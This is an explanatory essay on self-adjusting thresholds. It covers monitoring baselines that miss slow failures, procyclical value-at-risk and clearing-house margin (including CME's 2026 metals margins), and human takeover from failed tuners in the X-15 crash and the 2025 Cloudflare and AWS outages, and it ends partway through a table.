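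Holt-Winters forecasting can be even less sensitive to a steady rise. Its trend term gradually adjusts to the rise, which shrinks the gap between forecast and reading towards zero. The band also widens when forecasts keep missing. If every forecast is 10 too low, the average miss becomes 10 and the band allows a miss of 20. Dynatrace's formula has a similar effect. After a week of perfectly steady increase, the difference between the upper and lower quartiles equals three and a half days' rise. With n set to 1, the threshold stays well above today's readings however steep the rise is.

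The designers know that these alarms can miss slow changes. Brutlag wrote that trends over weeks or months "are not of interest" to a technician, because a growing service is bound to change. Microsoft warns users that "Slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert." Alibaba Cloud presents adaptation to gradual change as a benefit, since nobody has to rewrite the rules when traffic grows. The software can't tell from the numbers alone whether a rise comes from new customers or a fault, but an engineer often can, because she knows whether the company gained customers that month.

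Slow failures do occur. One kind is a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without giving it back. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) found small leaks in all three of the language-model servers it tested, and noted that the service users receive may stay stable while memory accumulates. One server leaked 31 KB an hour, or about 270 MB a year, which is unlikely to trouble a large machine. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) reports a more serious case. In 50-hour tests of AI-written applications, the response time of an image converter grew by about 0.77 seconds per hour. Software that sets memory limits automatically, such as Google's Autopilot, could similarly hide a leak by granting the program more memory.

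Products can protect the baseline more easily from a sudden failure than from a slow one. Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022) announced that its software would detect long outages and exclude them from its learning, because they had been distorting thresholds afterwards. This works only if the software detects that something is wrong. An attacker could also shift a moving baseline with data shaped to look normal.

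### Google's case for simple rules

Google's book takes the opposite approach to alerts. Its engineers avoid "'magic' systems that try to learn thresholds", except for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in the number of user requests. An alert that wakes somebody at night should mean a clear failure, not just an odd reading. It should also require urgent action and come from a rule the whole team can understand. Google prefers to watch for symptoms that users notice, such as errors and slow responses. It accepts more complicated methods for work such as capacity planning, where an occasional mistake does less harm.

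Defenders of learned thresholds reply that fixed rules become outdated. In Dynatrace's example, an engineer uses early data to set a disk alarm at 20 milliseconds per write. The disk later takes on more work, and the alarm goes off repeatedly although nothing has failed. Moura, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift*, simulated changes in workload and found that a fixed detector of gradual deterioration became much less accurate. A version that adapted to the changes kept an F1 score above 0.93 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problems found. Adaptation can help find slow failures if the software learns what deterioration looks like, not just what is usual.

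Keeping simple rules up to date also takes people. A Google team of 10 to 12 engineers typically has one or two who mainly build and maintain its monitoring. Many smaller companies couldn't spare them. Even at Google, a fixed performance target for Bigtable, its storage system, produced more alerts than the team could investigate. The engineers temporarily relaxed the target and switched off the email alerts while they fixed the underlying faults. An automated tuner might have relaxed the threshold too, but the engineers knew they had accepted worse service and meant to restore the target.

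The gaming platform in *AlertGuardian* combined the two approaches. Software filtered out 95% of the alerts and suggested more than 300 changes to the rules, and engineers adopted nearly 100 of them. People kept control of the rules without having to search ten thousand of them for faults. The platform still had 15,000 alerts a day, or about ten a minute, so further software had to sort and summarise them.

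### What recent tests measured

Two studies used data from IBM's cloud service in which researchers had marked real incidents. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (Dhyani and Mukherjea, 2026) compared six neural-network detectors. *ClouDens* (Doan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector that accounts for dependencies between services and tested it with different numbers of measurement groups.

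Language models can also read the system's logs, which may explain an unusual measurement. *Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated incidents and on harmless events that resembled them. A language model simply given the measurements and logs often had trouble with the harmless events.

In security work, companies also use language models to decide which alerts an analyst should see. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested models that could close alerts they judged false. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared a new procedure for investigating alerts with five earlier ones, using the same language model throughout.

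| Test | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dhyani and Mukherjea, six detectors | 12–14 of 18 incidents | 66–163 over about three months |
| Doan and colleagues, two groups of measurements | 9 of 19 incidents | 153 in 92 days |
| Doan and colleagues, all eight groups | 6 of 19 incidents | 402 in 92 days |
| *Dynamic Reasoning*, language models closing alerts | 12–17 of 39 attacks already detected | Cut from 33 a day to about 3 |
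| *From Investigation Failures*, best earlier procedure and new one | 40.4% and 3.1% of attacks | About 5% of the new procedure's alarms |

The detectors in the IBM tests missed between a third and three-quarters of the incidents, so an operator who relied on one of them alone would take a large risk. Most of these incidents were short, and each of Zou's simulated cases lasted seven and a half minutes. None of the tests measured how well the software detects a failure that takes weeks to develop.

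Dhyani and Mukherjea also show why somebody has to look beyond a detector's overall score. One version of their software scored 41 on a benchmark that rewards early detection, but produced 3,318 false positives. They preferred a version that scored 21 and produced 66 false positives. A tuner set to maximize the benchmark score would have selected the first version.

The language models in *Dynamic Reasoning* closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also removed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks that earlier software had caught. A manager who tracked only the first figure would think the models had succeeded. A fixed rule reduced the number of missed attacks by letting the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and rated the risk below 0.9. For the model that had lost 17 attacks, the rule recovered six and added 4.6 false alerts a day. Zou and colleagues also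 got better results when fixed rules checked the model's conclusions against the measurements and logs. The much lower miss rate in *From Investigation Failures* came from changing how the model investigated, so the high rates elsewhere in the table may be avoidable.

### Combining a moving baseline with fixed checks

Operators can keep a dynamic baseline for sudden problems and add checks for slow ones. One such check compares the baseline with a frozen reference, a record of normal behaviour from a period that people have examined. In the creeping example, the reference would stay at 100 while the baseline rose. An alarm set to sound when the baseline was more than 20 above the reference would go off on day 29.

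Somebody still has to decide when to replace the reference. An engineer who resets it to 160 on day 60 will stop the warning. She may be right to do so if the company has 60% more customers, but if the cause is a leak, she has approved the leak as normal. Requiring her to write down why the value rose would at least make her look for the cause.

A frozen reference also works only if the fault affects the quantity being compared. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually distorted the sensor readings of simulated robots. Software predicted each robot's next readings, and an alarm compared the prediction errors with those from before the distortion. The alarm almost never sounded unless the drift exceeded a certain rate, above which it almost always did. It never detected distortions that rose and fell regularly, however large. At one strength of drift, a one-legged robot fell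 after an average of 25 steps without any alarm, although it often fell without drift too. The runs allowed only 700 steps of drift, so the alarm might have caught some of the slower changes in a longer test.

Another check is an alarm that goes off when the baseline itself moves. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe one at the retailer Target. A language model scores the shop's product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours, and the software compares the average of the last seven days with that of the last 30. It issues a warning if the average has fallen by 1 point and a critical alert if it has fallen by 2. It also checks whether the share of very low scores has risen.

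This catches slower changes than a comparison with yesterday, but it can still miss a slow decline. The midpoint of the last seven days is 11.5 days later than the midpoint of the last 30, so a steady decline produces a gap between the two averages of 11.5 times the daily fall. If the average score fell steadily from 7 to 4 over 40 days, the gap would settle at about 0.86 and wouldn't trigger the warning, though the check on low scores might. Target's engineers also plan for the language model itself to change without notice, and recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of examples to detect this. Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured how quickly the drift checks detect problems or how often they raise false alarms.

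Absolute limits tied to the service people receive avoid this difficulty. A company might promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed, and that target stays the same after a bad week. An alarm based on such a limit can come too late for a memory leak, since users may notice nothing until the program crashes. Google therefore also recommends warnings about resources that will soon run out, such as a disk that will be full in four hours. The trend that helps a dynamic baseline miss a slow rise can be used to forecast when a resource will run out. If the program in the creeping example crashes at 200, a forecast on day 31 could give 69 days' notice.

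*Anomaly Monitors*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, explains how to make an alarm sound only when a reading is both outside the learned band and above a fixed threshold. This cuts false alarms, but in the creeping example the alarm would stay silent even after the reading passed the fixed threshold, because the reading never leaves the band. To catch slow failures, the alarm has to sound when either condition is met.

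### A test with planted failures

Engineers could settle much of the dispute by adding slow failures to a year of recorded measurements. Some failures would double a reading in ten days, others in 300. The engineers would replay the year to three systems: fixed rules that staff maintain, a dynamic baseline alone, and a dynamic baseline with a frozen reference and alert limits for the service users receive. They would allow each system the same number of alerts, perhaps two a day. Staff would revise the fixed rules and the frozen reference month by month, without knowing which trends the engineers had added.

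The comparison should measure how many failures each system detects before users would notice them, and how many hours staff spend on it. About 80 planted failures would usually be enough to distinguish a system that detects 60% from one that detects 80%. If the maintained rules detected clearly more, Google's preference would be justified for companies that can afford the staff. If the third system did as well with less work, people would mainly have to decide when to reset the reference. The test could also count how often they accept a planted failure as normal, to measure how well they make that decision.

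## What happens when many risk limits adjust at once? Value-at-risk and margin

Financial firms adjust their risk limits to recent data, much as monitoring software adjusts its alarms. Adjusting an alarm doesn't affect the servers being monitored, but a firm whose risk limit tightens may have to sell, and its sales can move the prices that every other firm uses to calculate its own limit.

### A fixed limit that shrinks the position

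Many trading firms cap their value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a specified small probability over a given period. If a fund's one-day 99% VaR is $2.33 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. A risk committee can leave the cap unchanged for years, but the size of the position that fits under it changes daily because software keeps re-estimating market volatility.

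RiskMetrics, a method that the bank J.P. Morgan published in the 1990s, estimates the variance, which is the square of volatility, with an exponential average like those used for moving baselines:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × return².

If returns follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times the volatility.

Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares with a daily volatility of 1%. Its VaR is 2.33% of the position, or $2.33 million, which is exactly its cap. The shares then fall 5% in a day. The new variance is 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 5² = 2.44, so the volatility estimate rises to about 1.56% and VaR to about 3.64% of the position. The largest position that fits under the cap is now $2.33 million / 3.64%, or about $64 million. The fund's shares are now worth $95 million, so it has to sell $31 million of them, even though nobody has changed the cap or their view of the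 shares.

If daily moves return to 1%, half of the extra variance disappears in about 11 trading days, and the fund may hold $76 million again. A limit like this is procyclical, meaning that it tightens in bad times and loosens in good ones, so it can amplify both.

### When a hundred funds sell

One fund selling $31 million will barely affect a large market. But suppose 100 identical funds use the same method, each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 2% the next day, and no other news or buyers arrive.

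| Day | Fall in price | New volatility estimate | Largest position allowed | Sales by all 100 funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.56% | $64 million | $3.1 billion |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.14% | $47 million | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.18% | $46 million | None |

The original shock was 5%, but the price ends up 13.3% lower. If $1 billion of sales moved the price by only 1%, the total fall would be 8.2%.

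The economists Danielsson and Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that comes from how market participants react to events and to each other. Their best-known comparison is with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Walkers adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and because they all did so at the same time, they made the bridge sway more.

A fund that checked its model after the second day would see a 6.2% price fall, far more than its VaR of 3.64%. It would probably conclude that it had been right to sell and that its volatility estimate was still too low. But the system's own selling helped produce that evidence, much as a fraud model learns from payments it has already filtered. The fund also can't predict the outcome from its own settings alone, just as a seller using pricing software can't predict the outcome without knowing its competitors' programs.

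If one risk manager alone overrode the limit and kept the whole position, her fund would lose about $8.3 million on the second and third days, compared with about $5.2 million if she followed the limit and sold before each fall. If all 100 managers kept their whole positions, none of their funds would lose anything on those days. So each manager has a good reason to follow the limit, even though it harms all of them when they all follow it.

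Real markets are less fragile than this example because many firms stay well below their caps, use different models or hold opposite positions, and investors without VaR limits may buy when prices drop. The size of the effect depends on how many firms are near their caps at the same time, which no single firm can see.

### Margin in March 2020

Clearing houses can affect many firms at once. A central counterparty (CCP) is a clearing house that stands between buyer and seller and takes collateral from both. If one defaults, the CCP still has to pay the other. As prices move, the CCP collects variation margin from those who lost and pays it to those who gained. It also holds initial margin to protect against further losses while it closes out a defaulter's positions. Many CCPs calculate initial margin with a VaR model, so it rises with volatility.

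After a 5% fall, a fund with $100 million of futures would owe $5 million in variation margin and, if the CCP used the RiskMetrics formula, about $1.1 million in extra initial margin. It would need the cash quickly, and if it didn't have enough, it would have to borrow or sell.

The pandemic tested this system in March 2020. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulation, studied the episode with CPMI and IOSCO, which set international standards for clearing houses and securities markets. Their *Review of margining practices* (2022) reports that daily variation margin calls by clearing houses rose from around $25 billion in January and February to a peak of $140 billion. Initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion over the month. Firms also left an extra $115 billion with clearing houses beyond what they owed, so the collateral held there grew by about 40%.

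Market volatility and the models' reactions to it accounted for most of the peak increase in initial margin, while changes in trading volumes and positions contributed less. More than half of the clients surveyed reported no significant increase in their need for cash, but some needed far more than they had expected. Clients met margin calls partly by borrowing against securities and selling assets.

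This doesn't establish that margin calls drove prices down. Clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks intervened to support funding markets, so we can't observe what would have happened without that support. The client survey also covered only a sample of firms.

By comparison, initial margin for derivatives that don't go through a CCP stayed fairly stable in the same month for a given portfolio under the industry's SIMM model. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO attribute this to the model's conservative design. Margin therefore doesn't have to jump whenever volatility does, but keeping it stable ties up more of firms' collateral in calm periods. The Bank of England's *Draft supervisory statement on CCP margin* describes the general problem as a "trilemma" between covering credit risk, keeping the average cost of margin low and limiting how sharply margin reacts.

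### Damping tools

A 2013 EU regulation required each CCP to use at least one of three tools to limit procyclicality:

- charge at least 25% more than the model's figure, and let this buffer run down when calculated margins are rising significantly
- give stressed periods a weight of at least 25% in the calculation
- never charge less than the margin implied by volatility over the past ten years.

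The table applies each tool to the earlier example. It assumes that volatility was 3% in the stressed period and 1.3% over the past ten years, and that the CCP releases the whole buffer after the shock.

| Tool | Margin in calm times | Margin after the 5% fall | Increase | Increase if volatility triples to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33% | 3.64% | 56% | 200% |
| 25% buffer | 2.91% | 3.64% | 25% | 140% |
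| 25% stressed weight | 3.50% | 4.48% | 28% | 100% |
| Ten-year floor | 3.03% | 3.64% | 20% | 131% |

In this example, every tool at least halves the increase in margin after the 5% fall, mainly by making firms pay more beforehand. The ten-year floor limits the increase most in the smaller shock and the stressed weight does so in the larger one, but margin still at least doubles when volatility triples. In 2016, Murphy, Vasios and Vause, economists at the Bank of England, compared such tools on historical and simulated prices and also found that the tools reduced procyclicality, by amounts that depended on their calibration.

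Unlike the other tools, the buffer requires a decision about when to use it. A CCP that releases it too early has no buffer left if volatility keeps rising, and one that waits too long loses its benefit.

### Whether the models are to blame

Gurrola-Perez, an economist who worked for the World Federation of Exchanges, has argued that margin models shouldn't be blamed for procyclicality, which is a problem of the financial system as a whole. A CCP's model is supposed to react to risk. If it didn't, the CCP could be short of collateral just when a member was most likely to default, and the losses could spread to members that had done nothing wrong. On this view, it is better to make sure firms hold enough cash for large margin calls than to make the models less sensitive.

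Variation margin supports his argument. Its $140 billion peak followed directly from price changes, so a less sensitive margin model would not have reduced it. A paper from the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members include clearing houses with an interest in the question, quotes the 2022 review to make a similar point.

But variation margin passes from losers to winners, whereas the additional $300 billion of initial margin stayed at the CCPs. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO also found that CCPs responded differently to market volatility because of their modelling choices. People chose those models and their parameters, even if no one chose the margin on a particular day in March. Gurrola-Perez is right that changing the models wouldn't solve the whole problem, but their designers can still make it better or worse.

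### Overrides

CCP staff can also override the model's figure. Suppose the model sets margin at 2.33% in a quiet week, but an election on Sunday could move prices sharply. Staff might charge 4% until the result is known. After a one-day shock, they might raise margin in several steps where the model would raise it all at once. Unlike a risk manager at a single fund, a CCP that softens an increase does so for all its members at once, so its decision could interrupt a round of selling.

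BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025) proposed rules for such decisions. An earlier draft would have made CCPs publish the total size and duration of their overrides. Some CCPs objected that publication could create false expectations about how they use discretion. They also feared a "race to the bottom", in which CCPs would avoid manual adjustments even when these were prudent.

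The standard-setters largely conceded in their response to the consultation (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2025). Only regulators would receive the size and duration of overrides and the reasons for them. Clearing members, the firms that deal directly with a CCP, would get an explanation of the overrides that applied to them. The final proposals also dropped a reference to "triggers" for using discretion, because a CCP may not be able to list every case in advance.

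The CCPs' fear is plausible, because an override that raises margin costs members money, and a published total could make a cautious CCP look expensive or suggest that its model is poor. But the CCPs were also defending their own freedom, and the standard-setters noticed that respondents tended to dislike proposals that added requirements for their own sector. FIA (2026), a trade body for the futures and cleared swaps markets, still wants public figures on the size and duration of overrides compared with the unadjusted margin. Publishing them a year late might remove much of the deterrent to overrides while letting outsiders judge how well a CCP uses its discretion.

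In May 2026, CPMI and IOSCO consulted on adding the proposals for CCPs to their existing guidance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *CPMI IOSCO consult on updated guidance and public disclosures* (2026), the draft defines an override as a discretionary, temporary deviation from the model's estimate in either direction. A CCP should specify when an override may be warranted, who decides and what adjustments they can make, and review each use afterwards. Its board would be ultimately responsible for material changes to the margin system and for establishing the override framework, but staff could still decide on individual overrides.

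The consultation closed on 30 June 2026, and CPMI and IOSCO do not appear to have published a final version by early December. CCPs would still have some freedom under the final text, since CPMI-IOSCO (2026) describe the approaches in the guidance as acceptable but not the only ones permitted.

### Measuring how sharply margin reacts

The same consultation proposes requiring CCPs to publish a standard measure of responsiveness for their most relevant products. The measure would show the largest rise in initial margin over one and 20 business days, alongside the change in volatility, for the past three months and the past year. A CCP's board could use these figures to see how its model responds to market stress, and users could use them to compare CCPs.

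Some members of the clearing houses' association object to the measure. CCP Global's *CPMI-IOSCO Consultation on Updated Guidance and Public Disclosures* (2026) points out that many CCPs calculate margin on a member's whole portfolio, in which positions can offset each other. If a firm has bought gold and sold silver, its margin may hardly change on a day when the figures for both metals jump. The association adds that a measure taken in a quiet period could lead firms to underestimate how much cash they will need.

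FIA supports the measure but partly shares the concern about quiet periods, and suggests calculating the measure over past crises such as March 2020. That would address the second objection better than the proposed one-year window, but not the first, so a firm would still need to test its own portfolio.

For that purpose, the draft guidance encourages CCPs to offer margin simulators. The derivatives association ISDA wants the simulators to replay crises day by day, because margin at many CCPs depends on the path prices took to reach their current level. Members also want enough information to replicate the margin calculation. The European Commission has adopted separate standards on margin transparency and simulators, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts RTS on margin transparency requirements under EMIR 3* (2026).

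Most investors reach a CCP through a clearing member, which can demand more collateral than the CCP does. Even if a CCP softens a margin increase, its members may not pass the relief on to their clients. CCP Global complains that the consultation leaves out the proposals on what clearing members should tell clients. The association has an interest in sharing the burden with clearing members, but the omission does leave a gap.

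### CME's metals margins

In January 2026, CME Group, which runs large futures markets in the United States, changed how it sets margins on precious metals. Until then, it had charged a fixed dollar amount per contract, which staff had to keep raising as metal prices climbed. Gold rose by almost 65% in 2025 and silver more than doubled, according to Kitco's *CME changes margin-setting methodology for precious metals* (2026). CME Group's *Performance Bond Requirements* (2025) and a second notice four days later record two margin increases in the last week of December. "Performance bond" is CME's term for margin.

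CME Group's *Performance Bond Requirements* (2026), a notice of 12 January, replaced dollar margin amounts with percentages of the contract's value. Finance Magnates' *Silver and Gold Price Surges Force CME to Change How It Calculates* (2026) explains that margins would now move automatically with prices. But staff raised the percentage for silver again in notices of 27 January, 30 January and 5 February.

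| In force after the close on | Gold, per contract | Silver, per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | $22,000 | $25,000 |
| 31 December 2025 | $24,000 | $32,500 |
| 13 January 2026 | 5% | 9% |
| 28 January 2026 | 6% by 30 January | 11% |
| 2 February 2026 | 8% | 15% |
| 6 February 2026 | 9% | 18% |

These figures are for ordinary accounts, and CME charged 10% more for accounts with a higher risk profile. The rate for silver doubled in nine days. Traders had about one business day after each notice to find the money.

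The new method tracks a metal's price but not its volatility, so these changes were still needed. A standard silver contract covers 5,000 ounces. At $80 an ounce it is worth $400,000, so a 9% margin is $36,000. If silver climbs to $100, the margin automatically rises to $45,000, whereas the old fixed margin of $32,500 would have shrunk from 8.1% of the contract's value to 6.5%.

If silver then drops from $100 back to $80 within two days, when the rate is 11%, the margin falls from $55,000 to $44,000, although such a violent move suggests that the next one could be large too. To protect the CCP, staff have to raise the percentage. At 15%, the margin would be $60,000. The change in method automated the routine work of keeping up with prices, but staff still had to judge how volatile the market was. The 2 February increase came after what Srinivasan (2026), in *CME makes latest hike in gold,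 silver margin*, called a "rollercoaster week" for metals.

CME later cut margins in April, by 21.4% for silver and 14% for gold, according to The Deep Dive's *CME Slashes Precious Metals Futures Margins Up to 21.4% as Volatility Shifts* (2026). Raising margins in turmoil and cutting them later is procyclical, even though a person approved the changes. Human control doesn't by itself dampen the cycle, because a careful employee whose job is to protect the CCP may well do what a model would.

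It isn't clear whether any of these changes was an override. The winter notices attribute them to "the normal review of market volatility" and record that risk-management staff approved them. The notices don't include the figure a model had recommended, so outsiders can't tell whether staff improved on it, made it worse or approved it unchanged. The comparison with unadjusted margin that FIA wants would show which.

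### Finding out whether overrides help

For each override, a CCP could record the model's figure, the margin it charged, the reason, and the date staff expected to end the override. It could then check whether later losses exceeded either amount, and compare the largest one-day and 20-day margin increases with and without the override. An override that raised margin would have helped if it covered losses that exceeded the model's figure. One that lowered margin would have helped if it made margin calls smaller without leaving more losses uncovered.

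A single successful override is very weak evidence. If margin covers 99% of daily losses, a 20-day override has an 82% chance of passing without a loss that exceeds the margin. If the override cut the true coverage to 97%, the chance would still be 54%. Across 100 such overrides, or 2,000 days, there would be about 20 uncovered losses at 99% coverage and 60 at 97%, a difference that is much easier to detect. Overrides tend to cluster in the same crises, so regulators would need to pool records from many CCPs and several crises.

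CCPs should also compare staff with a simple automatic rule, such as one that takes five days to phase in any margin increase of more than 20%. They could give staff old price records with the names and dates removed, and ask them to set margins day by day. If staff did no better than the rule, the CCP could adopt the rule and keep overrides for events that don't show up in price data beforehand, such as an election.

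A replay can't measure endogenous risk, because the recorded prices don't change when the margin does. To measure it, regulators would have to find CCPs that clear similar products and compare how much their members sold in the days after one CCP softened a margin increase and another followed its model. Regulators would need the size and duration of overrides to identify those cases, and under the 2025 proposals only they would receive that information.

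## Can people take over when automatic adjustment fails?

When staff at a clearing house override a margin model, they often have hours to think, and the model still gives them a usable figure to start from. Someone who takes over from a failed tuner may have much less time and may not know what it has just changed. The pilot of an American rocket plane faced this problem in 1967, as did engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon during two large internet outages in late 2025.

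### How the X-15 set its own gain

The X-15 was a research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. It climbed out of most of the atmosphere and came back at several times the speed of sound. A stabilising system moved the tail surfaces to correct unwanted rotation, and a setting called the gain determined how far the surfaces moved for a given error in the rotation rate. Suppose the aircraft pitched 2 degrees a second faster than the pilot had asked. With a gain of 0.5, the system would move the tail surfaces by 1 degree. In air thin enough to halve their effect, it would need a gain of 1 to make the same correction.

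Pilots selected the gains on two of the three X-15s, and a Honeywell system called the MH-96 set them on the third. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a sign that they were close to instability, and held it there. It did this by measuring the oscillation at one characteristic frequency, lowering the gain if the oscillation was larger than a preset size and raising it if it was smaller. The system therefore didn't need measurements of the surrounding air or precise advance knowledge of how the aircraft would respond.

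*Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a 1970 NASA paper by Thompson and Welsh, describes two weaknesses in the method. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could produce signals at the same frequency as the oscillation and drive the gain too low. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, and the gain then rose too high. On an earlier flight, the second fault had briefly left a pilot without roll control.

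Pilots still preferred the MH-96 for flights out of the atmosphere. One praised it for leaving him time to check his instruments and even do some "sightseeing".

### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 on its 65th flight. An experiment in the wing pod contained a motor that nobody had tested for high altitude. A minute after launch, the motor began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr's presentation of a later NASA review.

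| Time | In the aircraft | Ground control's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | Electrical disturbance begins | "Okay, right on track", six seconds later |
| 10:31:58 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights | "Right on the track", 21 seconds later |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers | "You are looking real good", 15 seconds later |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the steering rockets | "Real good shape", 20 seconds later |
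| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin | A request to retract the experiment and turn on the camera |
| 10:34:37 | Tail surfaces begin to oscillate violently | |
| 10:34:54 | Aircraft begins to break up | |

The noise repeatedly drove the gain down. This would hardly have mattered in dense air, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that steered the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail to work. It armed them when the average gain reached 90% and disarmed them at 60%, so the rockets were off for most of the time Adams needed them. No light or dial showed this, and the rockets happened to come back on just before each planned manoeuvre, which made the fault even harder to notice.

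The nose had already begun to drift to the right. Adams switched to a second stick that controlled the rockets directly, but he apparently misread his main attitude instrument, which had a normal mode and an occasionally used precision mode. Barshi and colleagues found that his responses fitted the normal mode, but the instrument was in precision mode. He turned the nose further away from the direction of flight until the aircraft was flying sideways and entered a spin.

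During the spin, large commands and rapid rotation hid the oscillation that should have limited the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and dived into denser air, where that gain was far too high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. Adams, who died in the accident, could have reduced the gain by hand, but he had 17 seconds before the aircraft began to break up, and violent motion may have prevented him from acting.

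### How much to blame adaptation

Procedure required Adams to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control of the rockets, and Barshi and colleagues found evidence that he forgot. They think disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But they hold the aircraft's design and ground control mainly responsible, because neither the aircraft nor the controllers warned him. One controller had noticed that the aircraft's altitude and speed data disagreed with radar, and another had reported a control problem to the flight controller. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction.

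NASA (2015) adds that controllers assumed the pilot had a better view of the situation than they did. A primary contributing factor was that nothing showed which mode the main instrument was in. The three X-15s had also acquired different instrument panels and slightly different emergency procedures, which worked on nearly every flight but caused confusion when something went wrong.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident that killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This doesn't establish that adaptation caused it. Thompson and Welsh pointed out that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the last failure. But they wrote that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", since its purpose was to cope with such imperfections.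 They also doubted that most aircraft needed adaptive control, because the X-15s with fixed gains had handled well at more than six times the speed of sound.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, blame the 1960s method rather than adaptation in general. They simulated an X-15 that suddenly lost 80% of the effectiveness of one tail surface. A reconstruction of the MH-96 lost control, while a modern adaptive controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that modern controllers would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely.

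That conclusion is much too strong. The simulation left out the steering rockets and used a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot, so it couldn't include a misread instrument. The electrical noise also lowered the gain on the real aircraft, which is different from disabling one surface. The simulation does make it plausible that a better tuner could have avoided the final oscillation. NASA has since designed an adaptive controller that adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller for its Space Launch System rocket. Engineers tested the adaptive controller in an F/A-18 jet on more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

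### Cloudflare's alternating files

At Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, a machine-learning model scores each request for signs that it came from a bot. The model relies on a file that lists the features to use. Software regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it across the whole network so the model could keep up with new attacks.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed access permissions on a database, which caused the query that built the feature file for bot scoring to return duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). The resulting file contained more than 200 features, which was the software's limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, though that doesn't quite fit its figure of about 60 features in normal use. On Cloudflare's newer system, the software crashed and visitors got error pages. The older system kept running but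 gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real people.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. But engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database. With half of the database updated, each new file would have had an even chance of being bad, and the network would have switched between working and failing about every ten minutes. Internal faults rarely behave like this, so engineers suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, failed by coincidence.

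By 13:37, they were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24, they stopped the software from producing new files and tested an old one. By 14:30, they had installed a good file worldwide and most traffic was flowing again, although some services did not recover until 17:06. Diagnosis took just over two of the three hours before most traffic recovered.

### Amazon's missing addresses

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, cut customers off from DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region*, the fault was in the software that maintains the service's internet addresses. A program called the Planner monitors the health and capacity of the machines that distribute traffic, and draws up plans for how much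 traffic each should receive. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The failure happened in this order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first finally applied its old plan, because its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second began a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

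This removed every address for the service in that region. It also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

The software that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a lease on each one regularly, and many leases had expired while the database was unavailable. Once the database was restored, the software tried to renew so many at once that renewals timed out before it could finish them, which created still more work. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies and, almost two hours after restoring the database, began limiting new work and restarting selected machines. That cleared the backlog of leases in about 75 minutes.

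Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing healthy equipment because new servers had joined before their network connections were ready. The results alternated between "failing" and "healthy", much like Cloudflare's files. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off automatic removal, and the equipment returned to service. They left automatic removal off for about four and a half hours.

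### What a takeover needs

People need to be able to see what the tuner is doing and stop it while the service keeps running. They also need a configuration that works and practice at taking over.

| | X-15 | Cloudflare | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible state | Not to the pilot, partly to the ground | Errors visible, cause unclear for two hours | Address fault found in 50 minutes |
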